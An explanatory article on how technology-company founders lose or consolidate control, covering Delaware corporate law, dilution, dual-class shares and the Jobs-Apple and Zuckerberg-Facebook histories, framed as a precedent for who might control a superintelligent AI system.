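# Co-founder ousters and the consolidation of control in technology companies, as precedents for control of a superintelligent system

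## Who controls a technology company

Technology companies usually start with a founding team, the few people recognised as having started the company together, though membership is sometimes disputed. The founders tend to share ownership and decisions at first, but they often stop doing so. An ouster is the removal of a founder from a position or from the company against their will, including by resignation under pressure. Consolidation of control is the broader process in which decisive power passes from a group to fewer people, or to one person.

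This process would matter far more in a company that had built a superintelligent system, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that only matches people at most of that work.) If a few people inside one company controlled a superintelligent system, would they keep sharing control, or would one of them push out the rest? The history of coups, in which a small group, usually from inside the state, seizes state power illegally, might help answer this. So might the history of companies, where founders have fought each other, their investors and their boards many times, mostly by legal means. It is not clear which history is the better guide, and the company record is hard to interpret without knowing which powers come with each position.

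### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors, the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and the chief executive directs the staff and the systems they run. Delaware law is the usual reference point because many American technology companies register there. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Directors face election at an annual meeting, and under the *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, the candidates with the most votes win unless the company has chosen another rule. A holder of 51% of the votes can therefore normally fill every seat on the board.

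Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually also remove directors between elections, with or without cause. The main exception is a company with a staggered board, where directors are split into two or three groups and shareholders elect one group each year. Shareholders can normally remove these directors mid-term only for cause, so a new majority may need two annual meetings to gain control of the board.

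Even a majority stockholder who wants a new chief executive normally has to elect directors who will appoint one. In Gorman v. Salamone (2015), a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that stockholders had adopted to let them dismiss officers over the board's objection. The court was concerned that stockholders would be making business decisions that the law leaves to directors, as the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger explained in *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015). A company's charter, its founding legal document, can give stockholders the power to dismiss officers, according to a note by another law firm, Hodgson Russ, also titled *Gorman v. Salamone*.

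According to an opinion from the Delaware Courts, the obstinacy of a family company's chief executive drove one of his supporters to change sides. That gave his opponents, a group of cousins, a majority of the stockholder votes. They used it to win a majority of the board and removed him.

Directors and officers owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on its behalf. Controlling shareholders owe a narrower one. Under the Delaware Code, they owe damages only for disloyalty, for bad faith or knowing illegality, or for taking an improper personal benefit. A controlling shareholder is anyone with a majority of the votes, or anyone with at least a third of the votes whose managerial authority gives them equivalent power. In practice, the duty mostly restricts self-dealing, such as a founder selling property to the company at an inflated price. Outvoting everyone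 else is not in itself a breach. Some companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

A founder can lose four things, often at different times: shares, votes, a board seat and a job. Shares are a claim on the company's value. Votes normally come with shares, but a charter can separate the two. A board seat gives a say in appointing the chief executive, and a job gives daily command over staff. Matthew Salzberg, a founder of the meal-kit company Blue Apron, stepped down as chief executive in November 2017 while he was still its controlling shareholder. He stayed on as chairman until 2021, according to *Ousted* (Aran and Pollman 2023), a study of founders who fell from power. Paul Sciarra left the image-sharing company Pinterest before it sold shares to the public. Some years later he had about a third of the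 votes but no job there.

Shares can also go back to the company. Founders and staff commonly earn their stock over several years, which is called vesting, and forfeit the rest if they leave early. For example, a founder whose 3 million shares vest evenly over four years would keep 1,125,000 and lose 1,875,000 if her colleagues forced her out after eighteen months. Founders therefore have reason to bargain over the date they leave. When Parker Conrad resigned as chief executive of Zenefits, a personnel-software company, in 2016, he kept his stock, including shares that vested within six months of his resignation.

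### Three founders and two funding rounds

Most founders of ambitious companies need outside money, which they raise by selling new shares. Each sale dilutes the founders, meaning that it reduces the percentage of the company they own. Suppose three founders each hold a board seat and 3 million shares, a third of the total. The company then issues 2.25 million new shares to a venture capital firm, an investor that buys stakes in young companies. No founder has sold anything, but the total is now 11.25 million shares and each founder's stake has fallen to 26.7%. When a second investor later buys 3.75 million new shares, the total rises to 15 million and each founder's stake falls to 20%.

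Board seats depend more on bargaining than on the size of each shareholding. For example, the first investor might ask for one seat. The second might also ask for a seat, and for fewer founders on the board, so that it has two founders, two investors and one outsider whom both sides accept.

| | At the start | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each founder's stake | 33.3% | 26.7% | 20% |
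| Three founders together | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| First investor | none | 20% | 15% |
| Second investor | none | none | 25% |
| Founders' board seats | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Investors' board seats | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Outside director | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Such dilution need not cost the founders any money. If the second investor pays $25 million for its 25%, the company is worth $75 million before the payment and $100 million after it. Each founder's stake is worth $20 million both before and after.

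It also leaves the founders equal to one another, but it changes who can form a majority. At the start, any two founders could outvote the third. After the second round, two founders together have only 40% and need an ally, while one founder who wins over both investors has 60% and can outvote the other two. The founders are already a minority on the board, although together they still own most of the stock. They cannot simply vote out the investors' directors, because Delaware law allows a charter to give one class of stock the right to elect its own directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause.

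Aran and Pollman write that founders generally lose their majority of board seats and votes as the company grows, though some avoid it. Investors also negotiate vetoes over particular decisions, such as selling off the company's assets, amending the charter or changing the size of the board. Founders whom many investors want to fund have won better terms in recent decades. A company can also dilute one founder's stake without diluting the others', as Facebook did.

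### Shares with extra votes

The device that has done most to protect founders from this arithmetic is the dual-class share structure, which has two or more classes of stock with different numbers of votes. It is lawful in Delaware because the one-vote-per-share rule in the Delaware Code is only a default, and a charter can change it. The founders typically keep super-voting shares, and the public buys ordinary ones in the initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of stock on an exchange. A founder's economic stake, meaning the share of the company's value, then differs from the founder's voting power:

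voting share = (own shares × votes per share) ÷ (all votes)

Suppose a company has 100 shares. If the founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each and everyone else holds 90 with one vote each, the founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, with 10% of the stock. At ten votes a share, a founder needs more than one eleventh of the stock, roughly 9.1%, for a majority. At twenty votes, the threshold is one twenty-first, or 4.8%. The law firm Cooley's *Considerations for implementing a multi class share structure* (2025) gives the normal range as 10:1 to 20:1, with a few ratios as high as 50:1.

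Now suppose two founders hold 10 super-voting shares each. Each has 100 votes out of 280, about 36%, so neither controls the company alone, but together they have a large majority. Super-voting shares commonly turn into ordinary ones when the holder sells them, so if one founder sells out, the other goes from 36% to 53% without buying any shares. Something close to this happened at Pinterest. Aran and Pollman report that as other holders of super-voting stock sold, the voting power of the chief executive, Ben Silbermann, grew to 37% and Sciarra's to 33%, while that of a third co-founder, Evan Sharp, shrank to just under 4%. Google's two founders held about 38% of the votes at its IPO and 57% a year later.

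Dual-class shares protect a founder from investors who want new management. In an ordinary company, those investors can threaten to replace the board by winning a shareholder vote, but they can't carry out that threat when insiders hold the votes, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Dual-Class Stock Revolution* (2026) explains. Adams and Ferreira's *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (2026) reports that companies with unequal voting rights rose from about 10% of American IPOs in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), which uses a somewhat different sample, counts 37 of 90 in 2025, including 15 of the 31 technology companies. The structure is most common among large technology companies. Measured by market value, dual-class companies made up close to 95% of technology IPOs in 2025 in Adams and Ferreira's data.

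A company is "controlled" if one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. The New York Stock Exchange does not require a controlled company to have a majority of independent directors, or to have nominating and pay committees made up entirely of independent directors. The company must still follow the exchange's other governance rules.

Some charters include a sunset provision, which ends the founder's super-voting rights on a set date or after an event such as the founder's death or departure, or the sale of a given portion of the stock. The research firm Minerva Analytics found at least one sunset provision in almost four-fifths of the 259 American dual-class companies it examined, according to *Dual Class* (2025), though usually not on the terms that investors prefer. Many large investors want these rights to end after a fixed period. The Council of Institutional Investors,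 in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), asked for a limit of seven years, unless each class of shareholders votes to extend it.

The council was writing to SpaceX, the rocket company that had bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and was about to go public. SpaceX has no time-based sunset. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has about 42% of the economic stake and more than 80% of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira. The super-voting class also elects a majority of the board by itself, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the council pointed out that this right lasts as long as a single super-voting share exists. Only holders of that class, which Musk controls, can remove him as chief executive. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this provision "not common" in the Miami Herald's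 *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, since boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

### Formal and practical control

The votes, seats and offices described so far give a person formal control, which is the legal right to decide. Practical control is the ability to have decisions carried out, and it depends on people who are free to refuse. Investors can decline to put in more money, staff can leave, and suppliers can stop supplying, so a founder with a majority of the votes may still be forced to step down.

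Money is the best-documented pressure on founders. Venture capital firms invest in stages, so a young company that is spending fast will need more money from them within a year or two. Aran and Pollman argue that the power to withhold the next payment often matters more than the investors' votes. Adam Neumann held majority voting power at the office-rental company WeWork when it abandoned its IPO in 2019 and ran short of cash. He had also borrowed heavily from banks against his WeWork stock, which was losing value. SoftBank, the largest investor, offered a rescue that included a $500 million loan to repay his credit line, and Neumann gave up both his job and his voting majority without being outvoted.

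John Foley's departure from the exercise-bike company Peloton in 2022 is a less clear case. He had nearly 40% of the votes and two co-founders had another 18%, so he needed their support to be sure of a majority. An activist investment fund campaigned for him to resign while his bank was demanding more collateral for personal loans, although Foley denied that the loans were the main reason he left. Conrad controlled three of the four board seats at Zenefits but still resigned after regulatory trouble and pressure from the company's main investor.

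Staff have influence over founders because a technology company has few other assets. Employees who lose faith in a founder may leak documents, walk out or resign in large numbers, and Aran and Pollman count complaints of racism and sexism at Pinterest among the pressures behind Silbermann's resignation in 2022. Because they chose cases in which founders lost their posts, those cases do not show how often such pressure works, and they concede that the frequency is hard to measure. They also describe founders who kept their posts through serious trouble or came back later. Adams and Ferreira's broader data give their argument some support, showing no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others.

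Control also depends on suppliers and on access to the technology. A company that trains AI on rented computers depends on the firm that owns them, and that firm may prefer one side in a dispute. Inside the company, somebody holds the administrator accounts and the copies of the software. A board can dismiss a chief executive with a valid vote, but the vote takes practical effect only when engineers close his accounts and start taking instructions from his successor. If they refuse, or if only he can close the accounts, the directors can go to court, but he still runs the system in the meantime.

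## Apple, 1985 to 1997: a board sides against a founder, who later returns

When Apple's board removed Steve Jobs from his job in 1985, the company's executives carried out the decision, and Jobs had too few votes to reverse it. He returned twelve years later with a much smaller stake. Within months he was running the company, and new directors filled most of the board.

### Three partners and a hired chief executive

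Apple began on 1 April 1976 as a partnership. Jobs and Steve Wozniak each took 45%, and Ronald Wayne, who worked at the games company Atari, took 10%. Jobs wanted Wayne partly to break ties with Wozniak, according to Fortune (2011). Any two partners would have had a majority, so Wayne could have settled every dispute between the other two. He withdrew voluntarily less than two weeks later because the financial risk worried him. He sold his stake back for $800 and later received another $1,500 (Fortune, 2026).

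Mike Markkula, who had retired early from the chipmaker Intel, joined Apple when it incorporated in January 1977. He invested money and taught Jobs how to run a company. The New York Times' *An 'Unknown' Co-Founder Leaves After 20 Years of Glory and Turmoil* (1997) counts him as a founder, though he was less famous than the other two. In 1981, after Apple dismissed its first president, Markkula took the job temporarily and let Jobs become chairman.

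The board then looked for a permanent chief executive and gave Jobs a veto over the choice, as John Sculley recalled in *Today Is the 30th Anniversary of Steve Jobs & John Sculley First Meeting* (2012). Jobs courted Sculley, then president of Pepsi-Cola's American business, for months, and Sculley joined in April 1983. Jobs could have asked for the post himself, but he told Lubenow (1985), in *Jobs Talks About His Rise and Fall*, that he had consciously decided to find Sculley instead.

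Each man was therefore in some sense the other's boss. Jobs chaired the board to which Sculley reported, but he also reported to Sculley as general manager of the division that made the Macintosh, Apple's new computer.

### The board's choice in spring 1985

This worked while sales were good. Apple released the Macintosh in January 1984 and sold about 250,000 units that year, but the division missed its Christmas target of 150,000 by roughly a third. Sales then fell to an average of 19,000 a month in early 1985. *Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs* (Uttal, 1985), the fullest account from the time, gives these figures and reports that the older Apple II still produced most of the company's profits. Jobs openly despised the Apple II and once described its marketing staff as members of the "dull and boring product division".

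Wozniak, who had designed Apple's first computer and worked as an engineer in the Apple II division, left that February. *Showdown in Silicon Valley* (Gelman, Rogers and colleagues, 1985) reports that he had in effect dropped out several years earlier, and that he complained when he left that Apple had lost its soul. His exit was separate from the fight between Jobs and Sculley, which had not yet reached the board. He would have been an unlikely ally for Jobs, since he told the same reporters that Jobs could not be trusted and put his own interests first.

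Jobs and Sculley were by now quarrelling over the Macintosh. Jobs wanted to cut its price, keep advertising it heavily and give less attention to the Apple II. Sculley thought that a public company with profit targets couldn't afford this. The board met on 10 and 11 April and resolved, without setting a date, that Jobs would give up the Macintosh division but remain chairman.

Jobs came to treat the missing date as a reprieve. He and Sculley had agreed on a likely successor, Jean-Louis Gassée, the head of Apple France, but Gassée wanted a written date for his promotion, which angered Jobs. In mid-May Jobs asked four of his senior managers whether they would stay with him if they had to choose between him and Sculley. They said yes without much enthusiasm. He also sounded out directors and other executives, and one director told him that the board supported Sculley. On 23 May his aides proposed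 calling the directors one by one to win them over.

Sculley, who was about to leave for China, heard of the plan almost at once. The next morning he confronted Jobs in front of the executive committee and declared that he was running Apple. The committee spent three hours trying to find a future role for Jobs and failed. Uttal's sources said that Delbert Yocam, who ran the Apple II division, and William Campbell, the head of sales, felt unable to speak up for either man. Their silence helped Sculley because he already had the board's support, while Jobs needed the executives to revolt.

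That weekend Jobs asked Sculley for some kind of operating job but did not get one. On the Monday he invited Markkula to dinner with his Macintosh managers, apparently hoping to sway the board through him. On Tuesday 28 May Sculley told him by telephone that he would have no operating role. The reorganisation Apple announced on 31 May dissolved the product divisions and split most of the company between Yocam and Campbell, so both men gained from Jobs's defeat, whatever they had felt in the meeting. By September Campbell was telling reporters that Apple had been "doing just fine" without Jobs, according to a press report collected in Technologizer's *Steve Jobs Steps Down the First Time* (2011).

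Accounts differ over who forced the board's decision. Uttal's informants, who spoke anonymously within weeks of the events, said directors had been goading a reluctant Sculley to assert himself since December. Gelman and colleagues wrote that Sculley made the decision and persuaded the board. According to a later retelling in Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history*, Sculley threatened to resign unless the directors backed him.

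In *John Sculley* (Greelish, 2012), Sculley begins his own account with the argument over prices. He says he warned Jobs that he would take the dispute to the board, and that Jobs didn't believe him. The directors then asked Markkula to interview Apple's executives and find out who was right. After about ten days, Markkula sided with Sculley. This account goes straight from Markkula's verdict to Jobs's demotion, omitting Jobs's attempt to depose Sculley, so it makes the affair look more like a business disagreement than Uttal's account does.

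These accounts can be partly reconciled, since directors may have wanted a change before Sculley was ready to demand one. The accounts agree on the main point, that both men took their case to the board and the board chose Sculley.

### Why the largest shareholder lost

Jobs was Apple's largest shareholder at the time. He had 7 million shares, or 11.3% of the company, worth about $120 million at the end of May, according to Bellew (1985) in *Apple Realigns Operations to Cut Costs, Bolster Stability*. Apple had gone public in December 1980 with a single class of stock outstanding, according to a registration statement released by the SEC (2018), the American securities regulator. His shares therefore gave him 11.3% of the votes.

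To replace the board, Jobs would have needed the support of shareholders with almost another 39% of the stock. Markkula, with 9%, had sided with Sculley. Other investors showed little sign of wanting to rebel either, and Apple's share price rose when Jobs resigned in September. His chairmanship didn't help because, as he told Lubenow, "my vote was just one vote" among the directors.

Super-voting shares might have prevented Jobs's ouster, depending on who else held them. The table applies a ten-to-one voting ratio to 1985 shareholdings.

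| Share of votes | One vote per share, as in 1985 | Ten votes per share for Jobs only | Ten votes per share for Jobs and Markkula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 11.3% | 56% | 40% |
| Markkula | 9% | 4% | 32% |
| Everyone else | 79.7% | 40% | 28% |

If Jobs alone had held such shares, he could have elected a new board, and the directors would have known this when they met in April. But early backers often receive the same class of stock as the founders. If Markkula had also held such shares, he and the ordinary shareholders could still have outvoted Jobs by 60% to 40%.

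### The resignation, and whether Apple fired him

Jobs was still chairman, but he had almost nothing to do. Apple moved him to a small building across the street, which he nicknamed Siberia. In July Sculley told financial analysts that Jobs had no role in running the company "either today or in the future". Sculley later said he had repeatedly tried that summer to interest Jobs in research projects, but that Jobs insisted on an operating job. Jobs said that nobody offered him any work, that the management reports stopped reaching him, and that he telephoned every senior executive to offer help and none called back.

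On 12 September Jobs told the board that he planned to start a company making computers for universities. The directors were interested enough to consider buying 10% of it. Early the next morning he gave Sculley the names of five Apple employees who would be leaving with him, including engineers and a marketing manager who had built up Apple's business with universities. Sculley said Jobs had promised to take only a few junior people who were not working on anything important. Jobs remembered saying only that he wouldn't take enough people to disrupt the company. According to *Steve Jobs vs. Apple* (Wise, 1985), executives discussed forcing Jobs off the board.

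Jobs resigned first, on 17 September. *It's Final* (Eckhouse, 1985) reported that Apple returned his letter because he had resigned as chairman without mentioning his board seat. The seat mattered because directors cannot normally dismiss one another. Apple accepted a corrected letter on 19 September and sued him four days later. *Apple Sues Jobs, Charging Misuse Of Firm's Research* (Gray, 1985) reported that the company accused him of secretly planning a competitor and recruiting its staff while he was chairman. The two sides eventually settled out of court.

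Jobs told Stanford students in 2005 that he "got fired". NextShark's *Why Steve Jobs Never Forgave John Sculley for ‘Firing’ Him* (2015) quotes him alongside Sculley's denial. Sculley has said many times that nobody fired Jobs. He maintains that the board demoted Jobs, who later resigned, and cites as support Walter Isaacson's biography, which drew on interviews with several Apple directors.

Jobs took something like Sculley's position in 1985. In his resignation letter, published as *I am but 30 and want still to contribute and achieve* (1985), he asked Apple to make clear that the decision to resign as chairman was his. He had good reason to ask, since newspapers were reporting that Apple might remove him. Sculley later had good reason to avoid being remembered as the man who fired Steve Jobs. The disagreement is mostly about which event to count. The board removed Jobs from the Macintosh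 division against his will in the spring, which was an ouster in the sense used here. His departure in September was formally voluntary, although by then he had no work and the company was considering removing him.

Sculley became more self-critical with time. He told Weber (2010), in *John Sculley, Why I Fired Steve Jobs*, that perhaps Jobs should have been chief executive with Sculley as president, and that a really good board would have settled this in advance.

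### How Jobs came back

The board had removed Jobs from his position, but he still had his money and his ability to recruit. In July and August 1985 he had sold 1.35 million Apple shares for about $21 million, according to Cult of Mac, which paid for his new company, NeXT. Apple could sue him and his five colleagues, but it couldn't make them stay. His later return depended on six people with that much money being able to set out to build their own computer.

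Sculley's victory did not make him secure either. AppleInsider's *25 years ago, Apple's board of directors pushed out CEO John Sculley* (2018) reports that Apple's annual profit fell from $530 million to $86 million in a price war. Sculley lost the chief executive's job in June 1993, and Markkula, who had backed him against Jobs, played a key part in removing him. His successor, Michael Spindler, also failed to turn the company around, and Gil Amelio took over in early 1996.

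In December 1996 Amelio agreed to buy NeXT, mainly for its operating system, for about $400 million. Jobs returned as an adviser and received 1.5 million Apple shares and $100 million. By March, Fortune (1997) was writing that the deal looked more like a NeXT takeover of Apple. Former NeXT employees soon ran software engineering, hardware engineering and American sales. Jobs's new shares were only about 1.2% of Apple's stock, and Apple had registered them for resale by the end of May, so he could sell them.

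Amelio resigned in July 1997 "after consultation with Apple's board of directors", according to a press release from Apple (1997). The Los Angeles Times reported it as an ouster in *Apple's CEO Is Ousted as Steve Jobs' Role Expands*. It is unclear how much Jobs had to do with it. Markkula said that the directors were already discussing a successor in January, before the NeXT purchase had closed. Apple had also lost more than $1.5 billion in eighteen months, according to The Independent, and this alone might have led the board to remove Amelio.

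The evidence that Jobs was behind the change of directors is stronger. A news digest circulated by Farber (1997), *apple stew*, reported that by 3 August Jobs was recruiting new board members and looking for a chief executive, though he was still formally an adviser. Two days later Markkula and two other directors resigned. Amelio and another director had already left. Apple's *Form 10-K/A* shows that only Edgar Woolard and Gareth Chang stayed on and that four new directors joined them. The new directors were Jobs, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, the former IBM finance chief Jerome York, and Campbell, the sales chief who had said in 1985 that Apple was doing fine without Jobs. Apple Matters' *August 6, 1997* credits Jobs with replacing most of the board.

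Some reports described Markkula's exit as Jobs's revenge for 1985. Markkula disputed this, saying he had wanted to leave for two years and had stayed only because of the company's difficulties. Jobs said he had felt betrayed by Markkula but still had "a very warm spot" for him. The two had recently spent hours at Markkula's estate talking about Apple's future. That doesn't settle the question, but it makes revenge alone a less likely explanation.

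In September the new board, which Jobs had largely recruited and on which he sat, named him interim chief executive. Former NeXT colleagues ran the main engineering groups. He gained this position without super-voting shares or a contested shareholder vote. The old directors had lost confidence in their own choice of chief executive and needed someone whom staff and investors would follow. Jobs, who also ran the film studio Pixar, could refuse to help on terms he disliked. Apple's share price rose by about a third on the day it announced the new board, but it announced an investment from Microsoft at the same time, so the rise can't be attributed to Jobs alone.

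Jobs was still much less secure than a founder with a majority of the votes. A Saudi prince was Apple's largest shareholder, and other investors held nearly all the rest. The new board also asked shareholders to abolish Apple's staggered board elections, which would allow investors to replace the whole board at a single annual meeting if they turned against him.

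## Facebook: one founder diluted, another given lasting control

Jobs lost his position at Apple while he owned 11.3% of its stock. Mark Zuckerberg owns only slightly more of Meta (called Facebook until 2021), but his super-voting shares now prevent anyone there from outvoting him. His control began before those shares existed, partly through the votes of a co-founder, Eduardo Saverin.

### How Saverin's stake shrank

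Zuckerberg launched Facebook from Harvard in February 2004. Saverin, a classmate, put in $1,000 at the start and ran the business side. In April they formed a company in Florida with Zuckerberg's roommate, Dustin Moskovitz. Zuckerberg took 65% of it, Saverin 30% and Moskovitz 5%.

That summer Zuckerberg and Moskovitz moved to California to work on the site, while Saverin took an internship in New York. Zuckerberg complained that Saverin was not raising money or building the business, and was slow to sign papers investors needed. Facebook later accused Saverin of freezing its bank account. Saverin accused Zuckerberg of spending his investment on personal expenses, according to Market Realist's *Eduardo Saverin's Settlement After His Lawsuit Against Facebook*. These claims were never tested at trial.

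Zuckerberg then created a new company in Delaware, which took over the Florida one. Saverin's 30% of the old company became 24% of the new one. This first cut wasn't especially harsh, because the company was bringing in an outside investor, Peter Thiel, and setting shares aside for future staff. Zuckerberg's own stake fell further, from 65% to 40%, while Moskovitz's rose to 16%.

On 31 October 2004 Saverin signed a shareholder agreement that gave him 3 million shares in the new company. In return he handed over his rights in the site's intellectual property and gave Zuckerberg the right to vote those shares. Zuckerberg also became the only director. Saverin lost more power through these terms than through the fall in his stake to 24%. Zuckerberg would have needed an ally to get a majority with his own 40% of the votes, but Saverin's shares brought him to 64%, and there was no other director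 to object to what he did next.

On 7 January 2005 the company issued 9 million new shares. Zuckerberg took 3.3 million and gave 2 million each to Moskovitz and Sean Parker, the company's president. Saverin got none. In an email that Business Insider published, Zuckerberg asked his lawyer how to cut Saverin's stake to 10% without the change being "painfully apparent" to Saverin.

If Saverin's 3 million shares were 24% of Facebook, the company had 12.5 million shares before the January issue and 21.5 million after it. The table uses those totals to compare that issue with one in which outsiders bought all the new shares. Percentages are rounded.

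| | Before the issue | After the actual issue | If outsiders had bought every new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | 40% | 39% | 23% |
| Saverin | 24% | 14% | 14% |
| Moskovitz | 16% | 19% | 9% |
| Thiel | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Parker, staff and others | 11% | 24% | 48% |

Saverin would also have ended up with 14% under ordinary dilution, but his co-founders' stakes would have shrunk in the same proportion as his. In January 2005, Zuckerberg's percentage barely changed and Moskovitz's rose, so most of the dilution fell on Saverin and Thiel. The 14% is higher than the 10% in Zuckerberg's email. Three million shares would be 10% of the company only if there were 30 million in total, so either the company issued more shares later or one of the published figures is wrong.

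The low price of the new shares made the difference larger. In an email reproduced by Gizmodo, Zuckerberg told his lawyer that he and "Sean" had agreed on half a cent a share. If buyers paid that for all 9 million shares, the company received $45,000. Thiel had recently paid $500,000 for about 9% of the company, implying a total value of about $5.6 million. On that valuation, Saverin's stake fell from about $1.3 million to under $0.8 million, whereas dilution at a fair price would not have reduced its value. These figures somewhat overstate his loss, since an investor's shares usually carry extra rights and are worth more than a founder's.

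### The duties at issue, and the settlement

Under Delaware law, a company may issue shares to some shareholders and not others unless its charter gives existing holders the right to buy into a new issue. Zuckerberg was legally exposed mainly because, as sole director, he was selling stock to himself. A court can require a director who engages in such self-dealing to prove that the price and the process were fair. A director who asks shareholders to give something up must also tell them the facts that matter to the decision, so Saverin could have asked what Zuckerberg was already planning when Saverin signed away his votes. The emails might have been damaging evidence, although messages between a client and a lawyer are normally confidential.

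Zuckerberg could have replied that Moskovitz and Parker were working full-time and Saverin was not. Vesting is the usual way to deal with that problem, and it might have left Saverin worse off. If his 3 million shares had vested evenly over four years and he had left after one, he would have kept 750,000, or about 7% of the company before the January issue. But the founders would have agreed to those terms in advance, and the same rule would have applied to all of them.

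Zuckerberg dismissed Saverin in April 2005. Facebook and Saverin then sued each other, and Saverin argued that the share issue was invalid, Market Realist reports. They settled out of court on confidential terms, so no judge ruled on whether the issue was lawful. Saverin reportedly came away with about 5% of Facebook, which would make him a billionaire. The company again listed him as a co-founder, but he never regained a say in running it.

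### Parker's board seats and his exit

Parker had reason to distrust investors, who had forced him out of Plaxo, an online address-book company he had co-founded, shortly before he joined Facebook in 2004. He helped Zuckerberg negotiate with investors and made control of the board a priority.

After the venture capital firm Accel invested in 2005, Facebook's board had five seats. Accel, Thiel and Parker each held one, and Zuckerberg held one and had the right to fill another. Police arrested Parker that August on suspicion of drug possession. Prosecutors did not charge him, but investors pressed him to leave and he resigned as president. Control of his board seat passed to Zuckerberg, who then controlled three of the five. Parker's ouster therefore strengthened Zuckerberg, though it could easily have strengthened the investors instead.

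The board seats mattered in 2006, when Yahoo offered about $1 billion for Facebook. Thiel and Accel's director thought the offer deserved serious consideration, but Zuckerberg, who was 22, refused to sell, and the two investors could not outvote him.

Facebook's other founders seem to have left by choice. *Defendant Eduardo Saverin's Memorandum in Support of His Motion to Dismiss* (Saverin, 2007) responded to a lawsuit by a rival site, ConnectU, that named as defendants the five people now usually counted as founders: Zuckerberg, Saverin, Moskovitz, Andrew McCollum and Chris Hughes. McCollum went back to Harvard. Hughes left in 2007 to work on Barack Obama's presidential campaign, and Moskovitz left in 2008 to start a software company, Asana. In 2019 Hughes, who had no way to push for a breakup from inside Facebook, publicly called for the government to break the company up, partly because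 of Zuckerberg's power over it.

### From borrowed votes to super-voting shares

In November 2009, more than two years before its IPO, Facebook turned its existing stock into Class B shares with ten votes each. The public later bought Class A shares, with one vote each. Facebook said that its existing shareholders wanted to keep control so that the company could focus on the long term.

This protected the existing shareholders as a group but did not by itself give Zuckerberg a majority. According to the 2012 IPO prospectus, he owned about 28% of the stock and controlled about 57% of the votes. About half of those votes came from agreements that let him vote the shares of investors and early colleagues, including Moskovitz. The prospectus also warned that if he still controlled Facebook when he died, control might pass to a successor he had chosen.

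Zuckerberg has since gained a voting majority through his own shares. Class B stock turns into Class A when its holder sells it, so other early holders lost their extra votes when they sold. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, the text of a shareholder proposal, puts his share of the Class B stock at nearly 100%. Meta has also spent heavily buying back Class A stock, which reduces the number of votes held by everyone else. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, credits these buybacks with helping to raise his voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in 2026. His economic stake is now about 13.4%.

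Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026. The Class B shares carried 3,424 million of the 5,620 million votes, or 60.9%. Someone who held all of them could sell about 110 million, nearly a third, and still have a majority of the votes.

### What the control has allowed

In April 2012, Zuckerberg agreed to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion. He negotiated largely alone and told his board when the deal was almost done. Instagram then had 13 employees and no revenue, but it became one of Facebook's most valuable businesses. Supporters of founder control often cite decisions like this one, which a more cautious board might have delayed or refused.

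Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality is harder to defend. Meta's virtual-reality division lost $13.7 billion in 2022, while Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds. The investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter asking him to cut staff and cap this spending at $5 billion a year. He cut 11,000 jobs, but the division's loss grew to about $16 billion in 2023. Unlike John Foley at Peloton, Zuckerberg had a majority of the votes, and he did not depend on investors for new money, so he could accept part of their advice and ignore the rest. Job cuts and advertising sales contributed a lot to the later recovery in Meta's share price, so the recovery doesn't show that the virtual-reality spending was wise.

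Other shareholders have repeatedly asked for an end to the arrangement. At the May 2026 annual meeting, a pension plan run by NorthStar Asset Management proposed moving to one vote per share, according to Boardroom Alpha, a governance data firm. The change could have taken seven years, according to the proposal text in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The proposal lost by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, with about 26% in favour.

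The totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) allow a rough estimate of how Class A shareholders voted. The Class B shares at the meeting carried 3.42 billion votes. If all of them went against the proposal, about 85% of the Class A votes were in favour. A separate proposal for Meta to publish results by share class also failed, although, on the same assumption, about 65% of Class A votes supported it.

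Most other shareholders apparently wanted Zuckerberg on the board but also wanted to be able to remove him later. If the Class B votes all supported the board's candidates, about 79% of Class A votes backed his re-election as a director. On the same assumption, about 56% of Class A votes were withheld from another director, the Italian businessman John Elkann, who kept his seat anyway.

### The non-voting shares of 2016

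Zuckerberg's majority is vulnerable because he loses votes when he sells or gives away super-voting shares. In 2015 he promised to give away 99% of his Facebook stock during his lifetime. That August the board set up a special committee to consider a way for him to do this without giving up control. Its members were Susan Desmond-Hellmann, Erskine Bowles and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

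In April 2016, Facebook announced a plan to give every shareholder two non-voting Class C shares for each share they held. Two-thirds of Zuckerberg's economic stake would then have been in non-voting shares, which he could have sold without losing any votes. Shareholders approved the plan, with Zuckerberg's own votes deciding the result.

Investors sued within days of the announcement. Fortune (2016) quotes their claim that the committee "did not bargain hard" and gained nothing of real value for the extra control it granted. According to FA Magazine, court documents later showed that Andreessen had passed Zuckerberg information about the committee's progress and concerns, which helped Zuckerberg negotiate against it.

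Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify. He said the share price had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy and still keep control for at least twenty years. The price had risen, but the timing suggests that the trial mattered too.

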